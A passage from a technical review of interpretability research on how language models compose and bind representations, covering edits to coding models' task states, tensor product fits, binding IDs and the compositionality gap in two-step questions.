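Christensen and colleagues used such edits in three tests. *Transport* replaces one function with another, as in the Rust example. *Installation* starts from a prompt that specifies a language but no function, and supplies the function. *Composition* starts from a prompt that specifies neither and adds two edits, one for the function and one for the language.

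Take a composition that should produce a digit product in Haskell. The researchers start with the state for an unspecified request, $Z(?,?)$. For the function edit, they compare prompts that ask for a digit product with prompts that leave the function open, in languages other than Haskell. For the language edit, they compare prompts that specify Haskell with prompts that leave the language open, for functions other than the digit product. With $F$ and $L$ for the contributions of function and language, the sum is

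$$\underbrace{Z_0+F(?)+L(?)}_{\text{starting state}}+\underbrace{F(\text{product})-F(?)}_{\text{function edit}}+\underbrace{L(\text{Haskell})-L(?)}_{\text{language edit}} = Z_0+F(\text{product})+L(\text{Haskell})$$

An actual request for a digit product in Haskell should produce this state, although none of the prompts used for the edits contained that request. The model then writes a program, which has to be in Haskell and pass all six tests.

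### Results on two and three factors

In the three selected models and RWKV-7, function and language edits taken from other contexts had most of the effect of edits from the same context. Combining a function with a language also worked well. Combining both with a strategy (loop or recursion) was substantially harder. Each condition had 36 trials (four functions in nine languages), or 72 when it included a strategy. Python was never the target because the models use it by default, which would have inflated their scores.

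The same edits had no comparable effect in Pythia, so they don't work in every language model. This control is less informative about whether a model has separate parts, because a model that writes code poorly could fail either way.

Strategy is probably the hardest factor because it depends on the language. Haskell has no ordinary loops, so a request for iteration leads to a different kind of program there than in Java. When Christensen and colleagues took a strategy edit for iteration from Haskell alone and applied it to a Java request, Gemma wrote valid Java in a Haskell-like style, which differed from what it wrote when they asked for iteration in Java directly. They conclude that the strategy's contribution needs a correction for the language:

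$$Z_S \approx Z_S(s) + \delta Z_S(s,\lambda)$$

The second term belongs to the combination of strategy and language, so no fixed vector for "iterative" can include it.

In the main experiment, all prompts for a task used the same wording, so an edit might have done little more than swap one familiar context for another. To check, Christensen and colleagues applied edits taken from some phrasings of a task to a prompt with a different phrasing. Most edits still worked, but the success rate was lower. The drop was largest for edits from the target's own language, and averaging over several phrasings seemed to reduce it. The suffix state apparently contains some information about the wording as well as the task, and averaging removes part of the wording information.

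The selection of functions and models also limits these results. All four functions are simple operations on a number's digits: their sum, their product, the sum of their squares, and the count of even digits. The researchers chose these functions because the models could solve them with the description hidden, and chose the models because they could do this. A digit product in Haskell is also a new combination only for the edits, since the model's training data probably included similar programs. The experiment therefore shows that the model can assemble a *specification* from parts, but the model may still rely on memorized code to implement it.

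Edits at the suffix largely failed on Mistral-Small-3.2, which shows how much depends on where the edits are made. When the description was visible, the edits were too weak to override it, and when it was hidden, the model could hardly write code. The model may still have reusable parts elsewhere, either at the description's tokens or in the code it has already written.

### Modified functions and invented algorithms

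Two further experiments are harder to explain by memorization. In one, Christensen and colleagues treated a function as a base calculation plus a modifier. For example, "the square of the digit product" combines the digit product with squaring. The four modifiers were squaring the result, squaring each digit first, adding one, and doubling. They derived the edit for each modifier only from prompts with a different base calculation, language and wording.

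In the other, the model read a program in one language, without any description. The researchers copied its suffix state into a prompt that contained no program and asked for the same algorithm in another language. Two of the four algorithms were arbitrary inventions, such as *Kanex*, which adds one to every digit of a number and then sums the results.

| Model | Modifier edits that worked | Algorithms that transferred to another language |
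|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 48 of 160 (30%) | 263 of 282 (93%) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 71 of 160 (44%) | 248 of 260 (95%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 of 160 (55%) | 173 of 177 (98%) |
| RWKV-7 | 111 of 160 (69%) | 307 of 307 (100%) |

The last column makes the results look better than they are, because it excludes cases in which the model couldn't write the program from its own suffix state. Each model had 360 pairs of languages and algorithms, and Qwen3.6-27B failed this preliminary check on about half of them. The check for RWKV-7 did not hide the example. Random edits never worked in either experiment.

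In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures with modifiers, the program contained a visible attempt at the right modification but got it wrong. The model had carried the modifier into the new context but made an error in joining it to the calculation. Approximate composition should produce errors like these when it fails, whereas a model that relied on the nearest stored program might leave out the modifier altogether.

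Christensen and colleagues tested whether a suffix state simply contains a copy of the example program by asking for the program in its original language. With the example visible, the three selected models repeated it word for word in 35 to 40 of 40 cases. With the example hidden, they did so at most once, yet the two Gemma models wrote a correct program in 30 or 31 cases and Qwen3.6-27B in 18. In these models, the state therefore contains enough information to rebuild the algorithm but usually not the program's exact text. RWKV-7, by contrast, reproduced the original program word for word from its transferred state in 35 of 40 cases. Its state may well store something close to a copy, although the model still has to translate that copy when the target language changes.

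Averaging can damage an unusual part. When the researchers averaged the states for *kanex* over programs in several languages, Gemma-4-31B wrote an ordinary digit sum, without the extra step, in all ten target languages. A state from a single program worked in 42 of 50 cases. The other models mostly got *kanex* right from an average, but a failed edit may still be due to the averaging rather than the model.

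The strength of an edit also matters. In Gemma-4-31B, a "squared" edit taken from the digit sum also worked on the product and the maximum, but only at intermediate strengths. When the researchers gradually moved the state from one function to another, the model switched abruptly between the two, and many programs near the switch were invalid. The additive decomposition seems to hold well near the states a model forms naturally, but much less well between them.

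Fine-tuning gave evidence that doesn't depend on edits. Christensen and colleagues trained models on nine Python examples of a single algorithm under an invented name. The capable models could then write the algorithm in at least two other languages. Pythia learned the Python version but did not transfer it to other languages.

### Two toy models that predict equally well

Nobody controls the training data of large coding models well enough to work out why shared parts develop in them, so Christensen and colleagues built a small artificial process to generate training data. One of three "functions" first generates a string of the symbols 0, 1 and 2 with its own statistics. For example, one function rarely repeats a symbol, and another makes every third symbol depend on the sum of the two before it. One of eight "languages" then turns the symbols into tokens, using tokens common to all languages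 80 percent of the time and its own private tokens otherwise. Runs of blank tokens interrupt the string and serve as the suffix. The networks learned only to predict the next token, with no labels for function or language.

The researchers trained two kinds of transformer. One could attend only to the current token and the seven before it, and the other could attend to everything. Both came within 0.001 nats of the best possible average loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the windowed model passed the composition test 99 percent of the time and the unrestricted model only 9 percent.

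The unrestricted model had almost nothing at the blanks to recombine. When the researchers hid the correct description after the model had read it, the model passed only 8 percent of the time. After an edit, it gave the target function a probability of about 0.33, equivalent to guessing among three options, compared with 0.95 for the windowed model.

The likely cause is that the windowed model has to carry information about the task forward before the description leaves its attention window, while the unrestricted model can attend to the description at any point. The unrestricted model also had four layers instead of eight, so the window wasn't the only difference. Something similar may have happened in the coding models. Those that performed best with a hidden description restrict some of their attention to nearby tokens, replace some of it with a running state, or are fully recurrent.

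A model can therefore predict accurately without having a reusable state where researchers look for one. The test examined only the blanks, so the unrestricted model might still represent function and language separately at the description's own tokens.

### Why training might favour separate parts

In *Transformers learn factored representations* (February 2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues proposed an explanation called the *factored world hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, transformers tend to represent independent parts of the process that produces their data in separate, perpendicular sets of directions, even when a more complicated representation would predict better.

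The main reason is economy. Suppose two hidden switches, each on or off, influence a sequence of tokens, and a network has to keep track of how likely each setting is. There are four combinations, and their probabilities add up to one, so a joint representation needs three numbers. If the switches are independent, two numbers are enough. When one switch is on with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.6, both are on with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the rest follow in the same way. For $N$ parts with $d_1,\dots,d_N$ states, the numbers of dimensions are

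$$\text{joint: } \Big(\prod_{n} d_n\Big)-1 \qquad\qquad \text{separate: } \sum_{n}(d_n-1)$$

With five parts of three states each, the joint representation needs 242 dimensions and the separate one needs 10.

Separate representations lose information when the parts depend on each other. If two switches are always in the same position, on or off with equal probability, each is on half the time. A network that stored only these two probabilities would assign 0.25 to each of the four combinations, although two of them never occur. Separate representations avoid this loss only if the parts are independent given the observed tokens.

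Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences produced by five independent parts with three-dimensional hidden states. Each token stood for a combination of five hidden symbols, but the network received it only as an arbitrary number from 0 to 431. They measured how many dimensions were needed to explain 95 percent of the variation in the network's activations. By this measure, representing the parts jointly would take 135 dimensions, and representing them separately would take 10. The networks used about 100 dimensions at the start of training and 11 at the end. Larger networks, which had ample room for the joint representation, gave similar results. The directions for different parts also became nearly perpendicular. The dimensions used by each part added up to 14, and all the parts together occupied 12, so they overlapped very little.

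In another experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the five parts, because an observer can't tell whether a given token is genuine, and that uncertainty affects all of them at once. The networks still dropped to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed there, and with more noise they slowly expanded and predicted better. Shai and colleagues take this as evidence of a built-in preference for separating the parts. It may also reflect a more general tendency to learn the few strongest patterns first, which in these data happen to be the separate parts. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs showed some of the same behavior.

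Independence alone doesn't explain why Python and Haskell should share one representation of a digit sum. Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, consider training data that mix many sources, and Christensen and colleagues add the case where those sources have a mechanism in common. Suppose the common mechanism needs 10 dimensions and each of 20 languages needs 5 of its own. A network that stores the mechanism separately for each language uses 20 × 15 = 300 dimensions, while one that stores it once uses 10 + 20 × 5 = 110.

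This is a plausible account of why coding models would learn reusable functions, but the support for it comes from small networks and data that researchers assembled from independent parts. In real programs the parts are linked. For example, Haskell programmers use recursion far more than Java programmers do, so a network that kept language and strategy entirely separate would predict code worse. If the account is right, networks should separate the two approximately and correct for particular combinations, which matches the results for strategy edits.

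In the skull-drawing networks that Kumar and colleagues studied, ordinary training tangled features that ought to vary independently. This seems to count against recombination, but each network learned a single picture, in which nothing varied. Representing features separately is more efficient only when the data contain many combinations of them.

### Adding two learned features at once

The function and language edits depend on researchers choosing the features in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* finds candidate features automatically. It is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

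$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i w_i$$

For any one input, most of the strengths $z_i$ are zero. Each $w_i$ is a feature's *decoder direction*, the vector the feature contributes when active, and $b$ is a constant.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to describe such directions. They gave Gemma 3 27B a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:", added one decoder direction to its activations at layer 16, and trained the later layers to complete the sentence with a short description of that feature. They then tested the model on 1,000 new features with especially reliable reference descriptions, and its answers agreed with the references 56 percent of the time.

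They then added two directions together, each at half strength. Training had paired every description with a single direction, so it included no such sums. The direction for "love and enthusiasm" plus the one for "coffee and its contexts" produced "love of coffee". River names plus "overflowing" produced "river overflow", and deadlines plus fatigue produced "deadlines and exhaustion".

Meng and colleagues report only seven selected pairs and no overall success rate, so their examples don't show how often recombination works. Even some of these pairs lose content. "Firmware updates and security" plus "version numbers" became "software version numbers", with no mention of security. The examples do show that later layers can sometimes read two features from one sum. How the model relates the two features is less clear. Nothing in the sum specifies that coffee is the object of the love, and the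 model could have supplied this from general knowledge, since people love coffee and not the reverse. The model couldn't use general knowledge to tell "Jerry loves Paul" from "Paul loves Jerry".

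## How do models keep track of which part goes where?

If a network represented a sentence by adding up its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation, because addition ignores order. To tell them apart, the network has to record which animal does the chasing. The problem of keeping track of which word or feature belongs to which position or object is called the *binding problem*.

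A network could learn a separate vector for every pairing of a word and a position, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. With 10,000 nouns and ten positions, it would need 100,000 vectors, and learning the one for cats-as-subject would not help it learn the one for cats-as-object. Approximate composition instead requires the network to build each pair from one reusable vector for the word and another for the position, which takes far fewer vectors.

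### Binding by multiplication

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to do this in 1990, the *tensor product representation*. It treats a structure as a set of *fillers*, the items in it, each paired with a *role*, the position it occupies. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the subject role and "dogs" fills the object role. Roles don't have to be grammatical. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the list 2, 1, 7, in which the digits are fillers and the roles are first, second and third. The formula is

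$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

where $f_i$ is the vector for a filler and $r_i$ the vector for its role. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in the first vector by every number in the second, which gives a grid of numbers. The grids for all the pairs are added together, and $W$ and $b$ turn the total into a vector of the length the network uses.

For a small example, leave out $W$, $b$ and the verb. Let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" (3, 1), the subject role (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Then "cats chase dogs" becomes

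$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{cats}\,\otimes\,\text{subject}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{dogs}\,\otimes\,\text{object}}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and "dogs chase cats" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column, (4, 3), is the sum of the two words and is the same in both sentences. The second column has opposite signs in the two sentences, so it shows which animal is the subject.

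We can find the subject of the first sentence by multiplying each row of its grid by the subject vector, which gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing by the squared length of the role vector, which is 2, gives (1, 2), or "cats". The same steps with the object vector give (6, 2) and then (3, 1), or "dogs". This procedure, called *unbinding*, recovers each word exactly here because the two role vectors are perpendicular, so the term for "dogs" adds nothing to the result for the subject. A slightly different multiplier works for any role vectors that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If there are more roles than dimensions, the result for each role also includes some of the fillers for other roles, but it may still be close enough to identify the right word.

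The formula is still a sum, but with one term per pair instead of one per word. Each term is a product of parts that can be reused in other pairs.

### Replacing a network's states with a formula

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the states of ordinary networks fit the tensor product formula, even though nobody designed those networks to compute it. With their method, DISCOVER, the researchers first decide which fillers and roles each input contains. They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's states. Finally, they replace the network's own state with the formula's output and run the rest of the network. This last step checks whether the network still performs its task with the replacement, while Andreas's tree reconstruction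 error measures only how close the fit is.

The simplest experiments used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Each network had an encoder, which read the list, and a decoder, which wrote the answer from the encoder's output. For each task, McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of each of four designs and fitted the formula with five different sets of roles.

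The best roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, so M in Q M Z C is second from the left and third from the right. With these roles, the decoders' average accuracy was above 99 percent in eleven of the twelve combinations of design and task, and 97.3 percent in the other.

This success is more convincing because several other sets of roles failed. When every letter had the same role, the formula recorded which letters were present but not their order, and accuracy was poor. The same formula did fairly well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, which don't need the original order. Roles based on each letter's neighbours also did worse than positions from both ends, even though there were 729 of them instead of 21, so having more adjustable vectors doesn't guarantee a good fit.

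The formula can't fit just any set of states, because it implies parallelograms like those in the additive decomposition. With positions counted from the left,

$$E(\text{Q M Z}) - E(\text{Q S}) + E(\text{V S}) = E(\text{V M Z})$$

since everything except V, M and Z cancels.

### What the full stop stores

A large language model has a separate vector for each token at each layer, so it isn't obvious where it would represent a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the full stop, the first token at which the model has processed the whole sentence. For each of seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b, they trained a new decoder to reproduce the preceding text, word for word, from the full stop's vector. The decoders were perfect on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". They usually reproduced exactly more than 85 percent of noun lists and more than half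 of the longer, more varied sentences.

The researchers then gave the decoders the formula's output instead of the models' actual states. For simple sentences, a formula with the roles of subject, verb and object kept accuracy at 100 percent. For lists, a formula that used each item's position from both ends did about as well as the actual states.

For the longer sentences, McCoy and colleagues compared these positions with syntactic roles, which describe how each word connects to the main verb. Linear position fitted much better. One possible reason was that the decoders had to write the words in order, so the researchers trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead. Linear position still fitted better. The full stop therefore seems to store a sentence mainly as an ordered list of words. Such a list can distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats",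 but it is simpler than a linguist's sentence diagram.

The decoders also did better on the formula's output than on the states they were trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy on the longer sentences rose from 71 to 96 percent. McCoy and colleagues' explanation is that the model's states follow the formula imperfectly, but the decoder still learns to rely on the formula's structure, so it makes fewer mistakes when its input follows the formula exactly.

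This is plausible, since the decoder could only have learned to read the structure from the model's own states. But the researchers compute the formula's output from the sentence itself, not by repairing the model's state, so it contains every word in its correct position even if the model has lost some of them. The deviations could also carry useful information that the decoder didn't have to report, such as whether the event described is likely. McCoy and colleagues suggest that such deviations might help networks handle the less regular parts of language.

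### GPT-OSS on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

The full-stop experiments show that a newly trained decoder can use the structure, but they don't show that the language model itself uses it. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weights model from OpenAI. They gave it arithmetic problems, syllogisms, short Python programs and three grammar tasks: making sentences passive, changing their tense, and turning them into questions. They replaced the model's states at every token of the problem, in all 25 layers, and then had the model generate its answer.

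In the best-fitting formula, each token's state contained the token itself and every earlier token in the problem. Roles such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in the list named x" came from the task. Each role also specified which token's state the pair was in, because "tall" in "the tall poet helped the spy" should affect the state for "poet" differently from the state for "spy".

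GPT-OSS did almost as well with this formula as with its own states. The largest drop in average accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. The model's original accuracy was 76 percent on syllogisms, 94 percent on passives and above 96 percent on the other four tasks. Formulas in which each token's state contained only that token did worse, so the model apparently packs several pairs into one vector.

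The arithmetic result also suggests that the model can do calculations while writing its answer. In 7 + −6 × 3, the formula has terms for the individual symbols but no separate term for the product, −18, so when the model used the formula's states, it probably had to do the multiplication at that stage.

Task-based roles fitted better than linear position on all six tasks, the opposite of the result at the full stop. But on the grammar tasks the advantage was small, and the task-based formula had more roles. The evidence that GPT-OSS uses grammatical structure as well as word order comes mainly from edits.

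### Moving a word to another role

If a state is a sum of pairs, subtracting one pair and adding another should change only one part of the structure. For example, subtracting "polite" as a modifier of the object and adding "polite" as a modifier of the subject should make the model treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". McCoy and colleagues took the vectors for both pairs from the fitted formula, whereas the edits to coding models used differences between average states.

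| Edit to the problem | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

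The average over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3 percent. Most examples in the table are above that average, so some of the other edits must have been considerably less reliable.

Editing the state at a word's own token was nearly enough to replace that word. Moving a word to another role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the states at later tokens. GPT-OSS seems to keep information about which word is present mostly at that word's token, and to spread information about structure over the rest of the sentence.

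An edit might succeed just by changing a word's place in the word order. To test this, the researchers used pairs of sentences such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, moving "popular" to describe the librarian shifts it from the fifth word to the eighth. But in the first sentence the word becomes part of the object, and in the second it moves from the object into a prepositional phrase. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. In this experiment, each edit worked every time on its own kind of sentence and never on the other kind.

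The separation was weaker for some sentences with relative clauses. In one comparison, the matching edits worked at least 98 percent of the time, but the mismatched ones also worked 39 and 61 percent of the time. GPT-OSS therefore seems to use grammatical roles and, to a varying degree, linear position.

### Predicting pairings left out of the fit

A successful fit doesn't prove that a network builds its pairs from reusable parts. With enough adjustable numbers, the formula can fit an unrelated vector for every pairing. McCoy and colleagues showed this by using DISCOVER to fit two artificial encoders almost perfectly, one that computed tensor products and one that assigned a random vector to each pairing of letter and position.

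The two encoders differed only when the researchers left some pairings out of the fit. For example, they might fit the formula on lists that never have C in third place, then test it on lists that do. The formula can predict the missing pairing if the encoder uses reusable parts, because other lists supply the vectors for C and for third place, but not if each pairing has its own unrelated vector. The formula passed this test for the first encoder and failed completely for the second.

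A decoder that knows which items are present but guesses where the unfamiliar ones go would be right $1/n!$ of the time with $n$ unfamiliar pairings, or 50 percent for two, 17 percent for three and 4 percent for four. The formula clearly beat this baseline for nearly all the networks in the study. The main exception among the language-model results was arithmetic in GPT-OSS. On the examples the researchers used to tune the method, which had two unfamiliar pairings each, accuracy was 43 percent for arithmetic, 94 percent for syllogisms and about 100 percent for code and grammar.

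These results depended on how the researchers fitted the formula. In three language models, the formula for the full stop was at first wrong on every tuning example with five unfamiliar pairings. Accuracy rose to between 86 and 90 percent when the researchers added a penalty for using more dimensions than the formula needed. The penalty doesn't change the language model, so the regularity must already have been in the model's states, even though ordinary fitting didn't capture it.

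This is the study's best evidence for systematic binding. It concerns only how the models represent inputs, because the researchers left the pairings out when they fitted the formula, not when they trained the models.

### What a good fit leaves open

The researchers have to supply the roles. For GPT-OSS, they used their own knowledge of arithmetic, logic, Python or grammar to write a program for each task that labelled every token with its position in the problem. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks where this was possible because they wanted to study *how* a model represents structure, not which structure. A short conventional program could solve any of these tasks perfectly. Most ordinary text is much less regular, and nobody has a complete list of its roles.

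A formula may also fit well even if it includes distinctions the model doesn't make. For example, if a network records only positions from the left, a formula with positions from both ends could fit it perfectly by ignoring half of each role. McCoy and colleagues say that identifying exactly what the network represents would require removing distinctions from the formula until the fit got worse, which they didn't do. They also used the same roles for all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, although different layers probably contain different information. The edits help reveal unnecessary distinctions, since moving a word between two roles should have no effect if the model doesn't distinguish them.

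The results support a description of the states that the network ends up with, but they do not show that the network computes tensor products. Several other proposed ways of binding vectors are special cases of the same formula, so DISCOVER would fit them too. Whether that description makes the networks symbolic is a separate dispute.

### Matching tags on names and countries

The formula describes how several pairs can share one vector. A transformer has a vector for every token, so it can also keep the members of a pair in separate vectors and mark them as belonging together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of this using prompts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about which city one of them lives in. To answer for Bob, the model has to connect him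 with Thailand and then name Bangkok.

They proposed that the model adds a *binding ID* to both members of a pair, much like matching luggage tags. For a person $e$ and a country $a$ in pair number $k$,

$$Z_{\text{person}} = f_E(e)+b_E(k) \qquad\qquad Z_{\text{country}} = f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

The tag depends on the pair's number but not on its contents. Addition is enough here because the model stores "Alice" plus its tag at one token and "Bob" plus its tag at another. If the model added all four vectors together, the sum wouldn't show which tag belonged to which name.

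To test this in LLaMA-30b, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the countries' tags. The model should then answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. Swapping the people's tags had the same effect. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97 percent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is strong evidence for tags, because damage to the states alone wouldn't explain why a second edit undoes the first.

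The tags were partly reusable across tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, the researchers removed the tags and inserted replacements. Accuracy was 88 percent with tags from the same task, 80 percent with tags from sentences about favourite foods, 71 percent with tags from sentences about coloured shapes, and 47 percent with tags from longer biographies. Without replacement tags, accuracy was 30 percent, close to chance. These figures correct for the model's general preference for some answers over others. Tag edits worked better in larger models.

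Many weighted sums of known tags worked as new tags, so the model doesn't seem limited to a fixed list. However, it couldn't distinguish tags that were too similar.

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception in a multiple-choice task, where a model called tulu-13b had to remember whether A or C stood for "Negative". The model stored the letter directly in the state at the end of the option's text. Copying the states for the last part of "Negative" and the space after it was enough to change almost all the answers, which wouldn't happen if those states contained only the option and an abstract tag. So even models within one family use more than one method of binding.

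### How a small network learned to bind variables

Feng and Steinhardt studied models after training, so their work doesn't show how binding develops. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters from scratch on simple programs. Each program had sixteen lines that each set a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the model had to give the value of the variable named on a final line. For example, given "a = 1", "b = a" and "c = b", the value of c is 1. Finding the answer took up to four steps, and other lines were distractions.

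The network first learned only to answer with a digit, which was right about 12 percent of the time. It then learned to favour digits on the first two lines, and accuracy jumped to 56 percent. Much later it learned to follow the chain of variables, and accuracy rose above 99.9 percent.

By the end of training, the network stored digits and variable names in different sets of directions in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues swapped only the digit directions between two programs, the answer changed as predicted 92 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the variable-name directions. One attention head helped with both the second and third steps of a chain. Csordás and colleagues mostly failed to find this kind of reuse. Attention may make reuse easier by routing information from whichever token has it.

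In a separate run, the researchers left a tenth of the variable-number pairings out of training. The network did about as well on these pairings as one trained on the full data, so it wasn't relying on a memorized list.

However, the early shortcut never disappeared. When the answer was on the first line, the network often sent that digit straight to the end of the program without following the chain. This worked for programs of the usual length, but accuracy dropped sharply when such programs were shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. When the answer was further down, the network performed well on programs of other lengths and even on chains of 13 steps. It had learned both a general procedure and a shortcut resembling template matching, and which one it used depended on where the answer was.

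### When binding fails

Language models vary widely in how many pairs they can keep track of. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) tested 30 open models on lists that pair nouns with one-word tasks. After each list and some unrelated tokens, the model had to name the task paired with one of the nouns. Three models reached the test's limit of 24 pairs: OLMo-1-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and the older OPT-6.7B. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, was right only 7 percent of the time with a single pair, where chance was 4 percent.

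The small Pythia model probably failed that last test because it couldn't retrieve the task at all, not because of binding. With one pair in the prompt, a model has only one task to choose from, so it could answer correctly without tracking what belongs with what. *Legible Failures* (2026), which uses a similar test with eight pairs, therefore compares accuracy with two baselines: 4 percent for guessing among all 25 possible tasks, and 12.5 percent for guessing among the eight in the prompt. A model that retrieves the tasks but not their pairings should score near the second baseline.

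Long lists also show that models combine several methods of binding. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) distinguished three ways to answer a question such as "What does Tim love?" after a list of people and foods. A model could find Tim's place in the list and retrieve the food at that place. It could look for the food bound to the name "Tim". Or it could already have a pointer to the food itself and follow that pointer in later layers.

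To test which of these the model uses, the researchers took its state at the end of one prompt and inserted it into another. In the first prompt, Ann was second in the list and loved pie, and the question was about her. In the second, Ann loved ale, the person in second place loved jam, and someone else loved pie. After the edit, an answer of "jam" indicates that the model used the place in the list, "ale" that it used the name, and "pie" that it used a pointer.

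With twenty groups in the list, the model relied mainly on place for groups at the beginning and the end. In the middle, place accounted for only about 20 percent of the model's answers, and the name and the pointer mattered more. The signal for place was blurred there, and many of the remaining answers came from groups near the intended one. A formula that combined all three methods matched the models' predicted probabilities with 95 percent agreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern in nine models from three families.

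The blurring helps explain why experiments with two or three pairs make binding look reliable. Feng and Steinhardt's tags may encode a pair's place in the list. They showed that changing a token's apparent position in the text had little effect, but this doesn't rule out a tag that means "second pair". Wu and colleagues describe a 2024 study that found such an ordering signal and, by editing it, changed which items a model paired. If the tags do encode order, neighbouring tags in a long list may be too similar for the model to tell apart.

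## Do models work out the middle step of a two-step question?

Language models sometimes work out the middle step of a two-step question before they answer, and sometimes answer correctly with no detectable middle step. If the question is when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born, the middle step is identifying John Boyne, and the answer is 1971. In most of the binding experiments, the prompt supplied the facts the model had to connect. Here the model has to retrieve both facts from its weights, and the first fact has to reach the part of the network that retrieves the second.

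If $f$ takes a book to its author and $g$ takes an author to a birth year, the question has the form

$$y = g(f(x)), \qquad z = f(x)$$

where $x$ is the book, $z$ the author and $y$ the year. Researchers call each step a *hop*. The author is an intermediate variable of the kind that circuit probing looks for, although the studies below mostly use methods that need no trained mask.

### The compositionality gap

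In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues reported that GPT-3 models often answered both steps correctly when asked separately but got the combined question wrong. They named this failure the *compositionality gap* and measured it as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, out of those whose steps it gets right.

Suppose we ask a model about 100 books (the numbers are invented). It names the right author for 80 of them, and it gives the right birth year for 60 of the authors when we supply their names. For 50 books it gets both steps right, but it answers the combined question correctly for only 20 of those 50. The gap is

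$$\frac{50-20}{50} = 60\%$$

The other 50 books don't count, because the model lacks at least one of the facts. The gap therefore separates failures to combine facts from missing knowledge. It doesn't measure overall ability, since a model that knew both facts for only three books and combined them every time would have a gap of zero.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models on 18 tasks.

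| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite, then translation | 3 | bogus → authentic → auténtico |
| Two facts | 9 | *Cape Fear* → Martin Scorsese → 1942 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 699 → 709 → 1418 |
| Spelling | 1 | responsible → responsibl → lbisnopser |
| Colours | 1 | colour code → code with its hue rotated → colour name |

Each prompt contained ten randomly chosen examples of the task and then a new input. For the book task, the model received ten titles, each followed by a year, and then an eleventh title. The prompt didn't mention authors or births, because Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't want the wording to push the model towards working in two steps. Only an exact match counted as correct.

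The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a gap of 20 to 100 percent, depending on the task. A comparison of more models used 100 examples from each of four tasks: giving a word's opposite in Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, naming the capital of a park's country, and giving the birth year of a book's author.

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405B | 39% |
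| OLMo 2, 1B | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement tapered off, and the gap was no smaller for the instruction-tuned 405B version of Llama 3 than for the 70B version. The two reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens of working before they answered, so they could write down the author's name and read it back. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of what a model can do internally. Khandelwal and Pavlick also caution that OpenAI hasn't published enough about o4-mini to explain its improvement.

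The prompt format probably accounts for part of the gap. A model shown only titles and years may not realize that the years are authors' birth years. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap was still clear, but it shrank faster as models got larger, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. Some of the larger models' failures may therefore come from misidentifying the task rather than from being unable to combine two steps.

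### Reading the middle layers with the logit lens

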